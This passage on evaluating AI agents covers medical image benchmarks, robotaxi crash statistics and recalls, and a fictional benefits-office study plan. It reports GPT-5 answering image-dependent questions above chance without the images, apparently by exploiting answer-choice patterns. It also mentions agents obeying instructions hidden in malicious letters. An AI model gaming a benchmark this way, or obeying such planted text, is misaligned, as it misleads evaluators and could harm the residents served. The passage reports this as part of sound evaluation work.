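A multimodal medical benchmark usually pairs a short case description with a scan or photograph and offers several answers. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, altered such questions to find out how much models relied on the images. They tested six models, mostly on question sets from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. These are some of the results for GPT-5:

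| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed, JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Images removed, NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Images removed, 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Answers reordered, same 175 questions without images | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Answers reordered, same 175 questions with images | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All wrong answers replaced with irrelevant ones, without images | 37.7% | 20.0% |
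| All wrong answers replaced with irrelevant ones, with images | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong answer, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5's score on the JAMA questions fell less than four points from 86.6% when the images were removed, so that score is weak evidence that the model can read medical images. Anyone can check a multimodal benchmark this way by running it a second time without the images.

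The results on the 175 questions are more troubling, because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Guessing would give 20%, but GPT-5 got 37.7% without the images. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with irrelevant ones, the score fell to 20%, so GPT-5's advantage must have come from the original answer choices. It may have seen the questions in training, since many are online, or it may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

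GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing to diagnose a missing scan is the right response, but it scores lower than guessing on this benchmark.

Two of the other results are weaker than they look. With the answers reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer of 175 questions right without images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign of shortcuts and the gain as probably chance, although the two are nearly the same size. Every model did lose points when the answers were reordered without images, which supports their interpretation. After the images were swapped, GPT-5 still changed its answer correctly about half the time (51.7%), whereas a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse, but they acknowledge that some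 of the new images may have been harder to read.

### Trials with clinicians

Expert users don't always do better with AI either. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and co-authors in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

Breast screening has produced a better result. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden, software rated the risk of each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, while in the control group two radiologists read every image. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would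 never have caused harm. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 therefore counted cancers that appeared between screenings. It found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, showing that the new method was no worse.

The software only rates mammograms, so it is much narrower than a multimodal agent. But MASAI tested the software, the radiologists and the rule for dividing work between them as one system, on the patients it was meant for. An accuracy score for the software alone could not have shown whether one reading was enough for a low-risk image.

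### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

A self-driving car is a multimodal agent that takes in camera and other sensor data and acts by steering, accelerating and braking. Developers can test its software cheaply on recordings of human drives. In open-loop testing, the software receives the recorded sensor data and plans a path, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human took. The software's plan doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In closed-loop testing, which can take place in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road, the software's steering and braking change what happens next.

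Suppose the software steers 5 centimetres too far to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each second starts again from the human driver's recorded position, so the error never exceeds 5 centimetres, which looks excellent. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up unless the software corrects them. Without correction, a car with 90 centimetres to spare on each side would reach the lane line after 18 seconds. The recording can't show whether the software would recover, because the human driver never drifted that far.

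An open-loop test can also penalise good driving. If the human driver overtook a cyclist and the software planned to wait behind, the software's plan would be many metres from the recorded path but might be just as safe.

Software can even match recorded driving well without any view of the road, because most driving continues at about the same speed and in about the same direction. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai and colleagues built a planner that used the car's recent movements but no camera images. It matched the recorded paths at least as closely as systems with cameras. Similarly, GPT-5 could answer most of the JAMA questions without the pictures.

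Exam questions are open-loop in the same sense, since they supply the important facts regardless of what the model would have asked. In conversation, a model that asks a poor question gets less information. OSWorld is closed-loop for the computer, which responds to the agent's actions, but not for the user, who never responds. Closed-loop tests still depend on how realistic the simulated responses are, and a simulated pedestrian may be as unrealistic as a simulated customer.

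### Driving 275 million miles without a death

On public roads the world is real, but deaths are so rare that a test needs an enormous distance. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or $\lambda = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. If deaths happen independently, the rule of three, with miles in place of runs, gives the distance without a death needed for 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one:

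$$n \approx \frac{3}{\lambda} = \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can produce evidence about them much sooner. If human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. Researchers therefore mostly compare injuries and airbag deployments. To extend the results to deaths, they have to assume that whatever prevents ordinary injuries also prevents fatal ones.

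### The crash record of a robotaxi fleet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. These are its figures for crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
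|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row implies about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% due to chance alone, but even 85% would be a very large improvement.

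The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure assumes a fleet that has had no deaths, and Waymo's table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. The figure also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software repeatedly.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the places where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, as a firm might weight an agent's success rates by its own mix of tasks. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo with a national average would be misleading.

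People don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, and Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. If it did so by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo would therefore still have an advantage without the correction, though a somewhat smaller one.

The researchers also had to match the units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. The national rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so using the crash rate would make a robotaxi fleet look much worse than it is.

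The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic rather than with a careful, sober driver.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides independent evidence. IIHS researchers examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury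 crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied more between cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reported reductions of 84% to 95%. One likely reason for the gap is that IIHS included crashes with only property damage, so Waymo may be much better at avoiding injuries there than at avoiding property damage. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

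### A recall that crash rates did not predict

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, five of them on the same day, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company suspended freeway rides, and in June it recalled 3,871 units of its driving system (NHTSA, 2026).

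Waymo resumed freeway service in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It recalled its cars again over closed lanes and issued a separate recall over failures to obey police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

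This would have been hard to predict from the crash statistics, because their human benchmark excludes freeways and the cars that entered closed lanes didn't hit anyone. Driving at speed among construction workers is dangerous even when no one is hit, and California acted on these near misses without waiting for an injury.

The incidents also came in clusters. Because the cars run the same software, a closure that one car handles badly can cause the same problem for every other car that arrives, as happened with seven cars on 18 May. This violates the mileage calculation's assumption that incidents are independent. A fleet could drive a very long way without harm and then have several crashes at the same place in one night.

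A repair also needs its own test. Waymo drove most of the miles in its record before the June fix, so those miles can't show whether it worked. The same problem arose with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo reported a fault that let its cars start moving again while a stopped bus's lights were still flashing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator later opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix.

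This is consistent with the crash comparison, because Waymo's cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers do on city streets and still be unfit for a freeway with roadworks.

### What carries over to computer-use agents

Robotaxi companies expose the public to a new system in stages. Waymo starts on closed courses and then runs phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Bean and colleagues recommend a similar progression for medical models, starting with invented scenarios and moving towards real patients only if people do well in those scenarios. An expense agent could likewise start by drafting claims that employees file themselves, and later file small ones on its own. Each stage limits the harm from faults that the previous one didn't reveal.

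Stages only help if everyone knows what the system may do at each one. For a car, engineers define this as the operational design domain, the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the system is supposed to work. California requires official approval of this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the matching passenger safety plan almost nine months later. When freeways proved unsafe, the state could remove them from the domain without affecting service on other streets.

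A firm could define a domain for its expense agent in the same way, such as domestic receipts under £100 on the company's own form. A Waymo has to recognise a closed lane from cones and signs, and sometimes it doesn't, whereas the harness around a computer-use agent can block every website outside a list and every payment above a limit, even if the model has misread the screen. The harness can't enforce every boundary this way, because the model still has to recognise whether a receipt is for a business lunch or a birthday party.

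Human baselines also carry over if they cover the same work as the agent. Suppose employees make mistakes on 2% of domestic claims and 10% of foreign ones, and a quarter of all claims are foreign. Their overall error rate is 4%. An agent that handles only domestic claims and gets 3% of them wrong looks more accurate than the employees, but it makes 50% more mistakes than they do on the same claims. Waymo's researchers avoided this error by comparing its cars with human drivers on the same types of road and in the same parts of each city. A firm would also have to look for human mistakes that nobody reported, perhaps by rechecking a random sample of old claims.

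Mandatory reporting gives outsiders evidence that a company might prefer to keep private. NHTSA requires developers of self-driving cars to report crashes, and IIHS used those reports for its independent study. But the rule doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox, Cruise or any other company. Without mileage, a rising crash count can also look like worsening safety. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A reporting rule for computer-use agents would need to cover incidents and the amount of use.

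Such a rule would also need a clear definition of an incident. Companies once had to report a car that scraped its underside entering a car park. IIHS discarded about a quarter of the reports it examined, often because they were duplicates or didn't describe a real crash. It judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough that a person would have called the police.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

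The mile is a natural unit of exposure for driving. A run of a computer-use agent can be a single search or a claim that takes 300 actions, so a rate of harm per run means little unless the runs are similar. Crashes are also hard to miss, at least when someone is hurt or an airbag goes off, whereas nobody may notice if an agent enters 28.80 instead of 23.80.

A robotaxi passenger does little more than choose a destination. The person using a computer-use agent decides what to tell it, answers its questions and judges whether the result is right. Participants in the medical experiment lost most of the benefit of the models' knowledge at these steps. An agent's record with one group of users is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform with another group than a robotaxi's record is of how it will drive its next passenger.

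A computer-use agent may face deliberate attackers, whereas very few drivers try to make a robotaxi crash, even if some are drunk or reckless.

Waymo also owns its whole fleet, so it can see what every car does and take them all off the freeway on the same day. A company that sells a model to other developers may not know which harness they use, which accounts the agent can reach or what it has done there. Some of those developers may never have defined an operating domain.

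## How to build an evaluation around real users

Suppose a county benefits office wants to offer residents an agent that reads official letters and fills in benefit forms. A resident would photograph her letter, answer the agent's questions and approve the finished form on her phone. Some residents have low vision or limited English. The vendor reports a high benchmark score, but the office wants to know whether its own residents would end up with correct forms. The office and its figures are fictional, but a real office could follow the same steps.

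### The claim and the people it covers

A benefits office could claim that residents who use its agent on their own phones to answer a letter about food or housing assistance will return a correct form more often than they do now, in every group the office serves. A test could show this claim to be false, whereas "the agent helps people apply for benefits" is too vague to test. Because the claim covers only letters about food and housing assistance, good results wouldn't justify using the agent for disability appeals.

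The target population is every letter of those two kinds that the office sends in a year, and the people who receive them. Residents who already use the county's website would be easier to reach, but they probably need the agent least. To find out how often residents fill in the forms correctly now, the office rechecks a large random sample of last year's forms and finds that 62% were correct.

### Sampling the tasks

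The office draws letters at random from its mailing records, which include people who never replied. It samples across the whole year because a rule change can fill one month with a single kind of form. It asks each recipient for permission to use the letter in tests. Those who agree photograph the letter themselves, because a clean copy from the office's files would be easier to read than a creased page under a kitchen lamp.

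Some people will refuse to share their letters, and they may differ from those who agree. Suppose letters with medical details make up 30% of the mailing but only 15% of the letters people share. If the agent handles 50% of medical letters correctly and 90% of the others, its success rate is 84% on the shared letters but would be 78% on the whole mailing. The office can correct for this by counting each shared medical letter twice (0.30/0.15) and each other shared letter 0.82 times (0.70/0.85). The correction works only if the medical letters that people share are like the ones they withhold.

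The office should also keep letters that are hard to grade. If a resident's adult son sleeps at her home three nights a week, two caseworkers may disagree about whether he belongs on the form, and she may need help with that question. Two caseworkers therefore grade each form without knowing who or what filled it in, and a third settles disagreements. The office also keeps letters that need no reply, for which the correct result is no form.

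### Recruiting by group

A random sample of 150 residents would include very few people from the smaller groups. The office therefore recruits more of them through libraries, interpreters and organisations for blind people. Suppose it gets these results:

| Group | Share of residents | Expected in a sample of 150 | Recruited | Correct now | Correct with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither barrier | 72% | 108 | 108 | 70% | 74% |
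| Low vision | 14% | 21 | 100 | 42% | 56% |
| Limited English | 10% | 15 | 100 | 42% | 52% |
| Both | 4% | 6 | 100 | 38% | 42% |

The 95% margin of error is about ±10 points for a group of 100 people and about ±40 for a group of six. Simulated users are a poor substitute for recruiting more people, since Seshadri and colleagues found that they were worse stand-ins for some groups than for others, and worst for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

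The average success rate across all 408 participants is 56%, but weighting each group by its share of residents gives 68%. The unweighted figure is lower because the office deliberately recruited a disproportionate number of people from groups with lower success rates.

Participants use their own phones, screen readers and languages. An interpreter can explain the study and the consent form, but shouldn't help with the benefit form unless residents will also have an interpreter when they use the deployed agent.

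### Outcomes and permissions

The office records five outcomes for each session.

| Outcome | What the office counts |
|---|---|
| Correct result | The caseworkers find every required field correct |
| Undetected error | The form is wrong, and neither the agent nor the resident noticed before she approved it |
| Time | Minutes from opening the letter to approving the form or giving up |
| Need for help | Any call to the office or question to a relative |
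| Harm | A lost or delayed benefit, a debt, or private details sent to the wrong person |

Suppose a resident earns $900 every two weeks and the form asks for monthly income. The right figure is $1,950, because a year has 26 pay periods, but an agent that doubles her pay will enter $1,800. If she approves the form, that is an undetected error, and it becomes a harm if the county later demands repayment of benefits. An agent that stopped and sent her to a caseworker would also have failed to produce a correct form, but she would know she still had to finish it. Some harms take months to appear, so the office has to follow the cases after the sessions end.

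During the study, the agent has to run as it will in service, with the same model version, app, instructions, step limit and permissions. If the deployed agent can submit a form only after the resident approves it, the test version needs that rule too. The agent writes to a copy of the benefits system, and a caseworker makes sure each participant's real form is correct. Testers also try to mislead the agent with malicious letters, adapting their attacks as they learn.

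### Thresholds

The office sets its thresholds before the first session. If it chose them afterwards, it could easily choose ones that the agent happened to pass. Five outcomes in four groups produce 20 results, and if each had an independent 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

Each group also needs its own baseline. If the office required a 62% success rate for everyone, it would reject the agent for people with low vision, even though their rate had risen from 42% to 56%. The office could instead require the lower end of each group's 95% interval to exceed that group's current rate. The agent would then pass for people with low vision and, narrowly, for those with limited English. The other two groups gained four points each, too little to confirm with samples of this size. The results therefore don't support the claim about every group, and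 the office can either narrow it or test more people.

### Correcting a simulated sample with a human one

The office can also test the claim for residents as a whole. If 150 randomly chosen residents succeed 68% of the time, the margin is ±7.5 points, so the interval extends down to 60.5%, below the current rate of 62%. Simulated residents are much cheaper, so the office runs the agent with them on 1,000 other letters and measures a success rate of 74%, with a margin of ±2.7 points. But simulated users can be wrong in ways that a larger sample doesn't fix, and this narrower interval doesn't include the 68% measured with real residents.

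Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two kinds of result. The office runs the agent twice on each of the 150 letters, once with the real recipient and once with a simulated one. The average difference shows how far the simulation is off, and the office adds it to the result from the 1,000 letters:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

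Here $\tilde f_j$ is the simulated result on each of the $N = 1{,}000$ letters, while $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the human and simulated results on each of the $n = 150$. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If people's success rate is six points lower than the simulated residents' on the same letters, the estimate is 74 − 6, or 68%.

The 95% margin depends on how much the differences vary from letter to letter:

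$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

Suppose that only the simulated resident succeeds on 11% of the letters and only the real one on 5%. They disagree on 16% of letters, and the average difference is −6 points. The variance of the differences is $0.16 - 0.06^2$, or 0.156, which gives a margin of ±6.9 points, hardly better than the ±7.5 from the 150 people alone. If they disagree on only 7% of letters, with the same average difference, the margin falls to ±4.9.

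| Share of letters on which they disagree | People alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | ±7.5 | ±6.9 | ±6.1 |
| 7% | ±7.5 | ±4.9 | ±4.6 |

For the last column, the evaluator multiplies every simulated result by a weight $\lambda$, a refinement that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes. The estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the simulation is biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.57 in the 16% case. If the disagreement rate exceeded about 19%, adding the simulated results without a weight would give a wider margin than using people alone.

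Chen and colleagues also show how to plan the size of the human sample. If the true success rate is 68%, the office needs about 475 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 62%. With the 1,000 simulated results and the best weight, the office needs about 340 people at 16% disagreement and 195 at 7%. By their rule of thumb, a very large simulated sample reduces the number of people needed by a fraction $R^2$, the squared correlation between simulated and human results. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.38 at 16% disagreement and 0.70 at 7%.

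A disagreement rate as low as 7% may be hard to reach, because an agent's results vary even when the user doesn't change. In the earlier macOS benchmark, Claude's results on two variants of the same task differed about 15% of the time. To reduce this randomness, the office could run each letter several times with a simulated resident and use the average as its prediction.

### When the correction is valid

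The 150 letters and the 1,000 letters have to come from the same population. If the office invented the 1,000 to protect people's privacy, the difference it measured on real letters might not apply to them. The simulated residents also need the same kind of information in both samples. If a researcher interviews the 150 participants and writes detailed notes for their simulated counterparts, those counterparts will probably do better than the 1,000 simulated residents who have only a letter and a case file.

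*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, paired human participants with simulated ones in two ways. In one, GPT-4o ranked conversations that a participant had already had. In the other, GPT-4o talked to the chatbots itself and then ranked those conversations. The benefits office needs the second design because it has no human conversations for the 1,000 letters.

The office also has to finish building the simulated residents before it compares them with people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the same correction to simulated survey answers, assumes that the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them. If the office uses its 150 comparisons to make the simulated residents more realistic, it will need new comparisons to measure the remaining error.

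The difference between people and simulations may vary by group, so a single correction of −6 could be too large for some residents and too small for others. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes methods that correct each group separately. According to the paper, the usual margin becomes unreliable in small samples, and bootstrap methods, which resample the data many times, are an alternative.

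### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a good study can miss rare errors, so the office gives the agent more freedom gradually. A serious error here means that the resident approved a wrong form without noticing the mistake, and that the mistake could change or delay someone's benefit.

| Stage | What the agent does | What staff check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Fills in a copy while a caseworker handles the real form | Every form | Correct more often than residents' own forms |
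| Supervised use | Helps residents, but cannot submit | Every form before submission | Undetected errors on no more than 5% of forms |
| Limited use | Submits simple forms, such as changes of address | Every form before any payment changes | 300 forms in a row without a serious error |
| Wider use | Submits every kind of form that has passed the earlier stages | A random one in 20 | No end to the checks |

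In the first stage, the agent doesn't talk to residents, so the office learns how well the agent reads letters but not whether residents understand its questions. In the second, caseworkers may stop reading carefully after a hundred correct forms. The office can slip a few forms with deliberate mistakes into the pile and count how many the caseworkers catch.

By the rule of three, 300 forms without a serious error support a claim that fewer than 1% contain one. Even an agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time, so the office should expect limited use to last longer than the minimum.

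It also needs stopping rules. For example, it could suspend the agent as soon as staff find a third serious error in any block of 100 checked forms. An agent with a 5% error rate has an 88% chance of triggering this rule within one block, while an agent with a 1% rate has an 8% chance. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of blocks. Over ten blocks, an agent with a 1% rate has a 56% chance of at least one suspension, and an agent with a 0.5% rate has a 13% chance.

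The office should stop the agent the first time some failures happen, such as sending one resident's documents to another or obeying an instruction hidden in a letter. Other failures need a narrower response. If two residents get the same wrong result on a redesigned housing form, for example, the office can remove that form from the agent's operating domain and keep using the agent for everything else.

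The office decides beforehand who can suspend the agent, and that shouldn't be the person whose project depends on the launch. After a suspension, staff recheck the forms processed since the last batch without errors and contact anyone affected. Once the agent is repaired, it goes back to supervised use.

### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining red-teaming, model testing and field testing in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In model testing, evaluators send an application a fixed set of prompts, and in field testing, people use it much as they ordinarily would. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for discussing television without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel.

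All the applications were chatbots, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about multimodal agents. The field testers chose the trip, meal or programme themselves, so their goals were more realistic than scripted ones. Afterwards, they reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to take the trip or cook the meal, but stated intentions are weaker evidence than what people later do.

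NIST had planned for field tests that might involve several thousand people. According to Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, the pilot's user ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
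|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores, and the highest came from a different kind of test for each application. Fixed prompts alone would have made the television application look much safer than field testing did, and the meal planner much riskier. However, the three kinds of test used partly different questions, and the scores have no margins of error. NIST warns against comparing the applications.

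Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's users may have missed problems that expert annotators noticed, or that the fixed prompts were unlike real use. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Annotators gave the field-test conversations a risk score of 3.56, while users gave them 2.03, so users did report fewer problems. But annotators scored the fixed prompts much higher, at 6.30, and those prompts included requests that few people planning dinner would make, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

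The pilot also shows that expert grading can be difficult. When annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases, or 15%. The benefits office would need to decide in advance how to count such answers.

NIST's newer publications are mostly guidance for people who run their own tests. In August 2026 NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and in September it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon framework as a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment. The benefits office could use this guidance, but it couldn't ask ARIA to approve its agent, because ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine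 How AI Is Evaluated*.

### Cost and delay

Tests with people are expensive. About 20 people were due to work on the ARIA pilot, none of them full time, according to Technical.ly. If each of the benefits office's 408 sessions costs $150 for the participant, a facilitator and the graders, the total is $61,200. For an office that handles 20,000 forms a year, that is about $3 per form in the first year. A small charity couldn't spread the cost over as many forms, but several charities could share a study if they used the same agent and served similar people.

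Simulated residents don't always save money. Running the agent with them on all 1,150 letters at $5 each would cost $5,750, not counting the work of building the simulation. At 16% disagreement, the simple correction improves the estimate about as much as 26 more human sessions, which would cost $3,900. With the best weight, the improvement equals that from about 75 more sessions, which would cost $11,250. The office could run 50 comparisons first to see whether the simulation matches people closely enough to justify the expense.

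At eight sessions a day, the study would take about ten weeks. If the agent raises the share of correct forms from 62% to 68%, waiting that long would mean roughly 230 more wrong forms. The office can reduce that number by starting the observation stage while the study is still running. But if the agent makes more mistakes than residents do, the delay will prevent errors.

### Privacy

Benefit letters contain medical details, income and information about other members of the household. County caseworkers already handle such documents, so they can grade the agent's results without showing the letters to outside researchers. But the agent's vendor may also receive photographs of the letters, so its contract should limit how long it can keep them and forbid it to train models on them.

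People who depend on the office for rent or food may feel unable to refuse its request. The person asking for consent should be someone who doesn't decide claims, and should explain that refusing won't affect the resident's benefits. Participants also need a way to withdraw a letter later. If the participant agrees, the office can delete the image and keep only the grade and the type of form.

### Models that change before the study ends

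A vendor might replace its model during the ten weeks. The office can require access to the tested version for a fixed period, but it will eventually have to decide whether the old results apply to a newer version.

Recorded sessions can help with that decision. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses recordings of people working with coding agents to build simulated users, who then work with a different agent. A language model extracts each user's goals, citing the messages that support them and leaving out work the original agent did unprompted. It also lists every action the user objected to. Another model judges the new agent's work without reading the user's messages. The recordings cover 89 coding tasks, so the method would need to be tested separately on benefit forms.

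Simulated users can also mislead someone comparing two versions of an agent. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) treats such comparisons as observational studies, because the two groups of users may differ in more than which agent they meet. In one test, the researchers had an agent praise or criticize a book or film, and asked the simulated users about characteristics such as income, education and religion. The benefits office could reduce this risk by giving each simulated resident the same written background when testing both versions.

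The office also can't reuse its old six-point correction for a new version, which might ask questions that confuse real people far more. If the new version succeeds with simulated residents 80% of the time, the correction gives 74%, but the rate with real people could be much lower. Fifty new comparisons with people would have a margin of about ±11 points if simulated and real outcomes differed in 16% of them, which is enough to detect a large problem but not a small one.

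Once the agent is in wider use, the office can randomly assign residents to the old or new version and have caseworkers grade the forms. It would need about 360 forms from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 58% correct. At 20,000 forms a year, the office would receive the total of about 720 in two weeks or so if everyone uses the agent. Detecting a five-point fall would take about four times as many forms.
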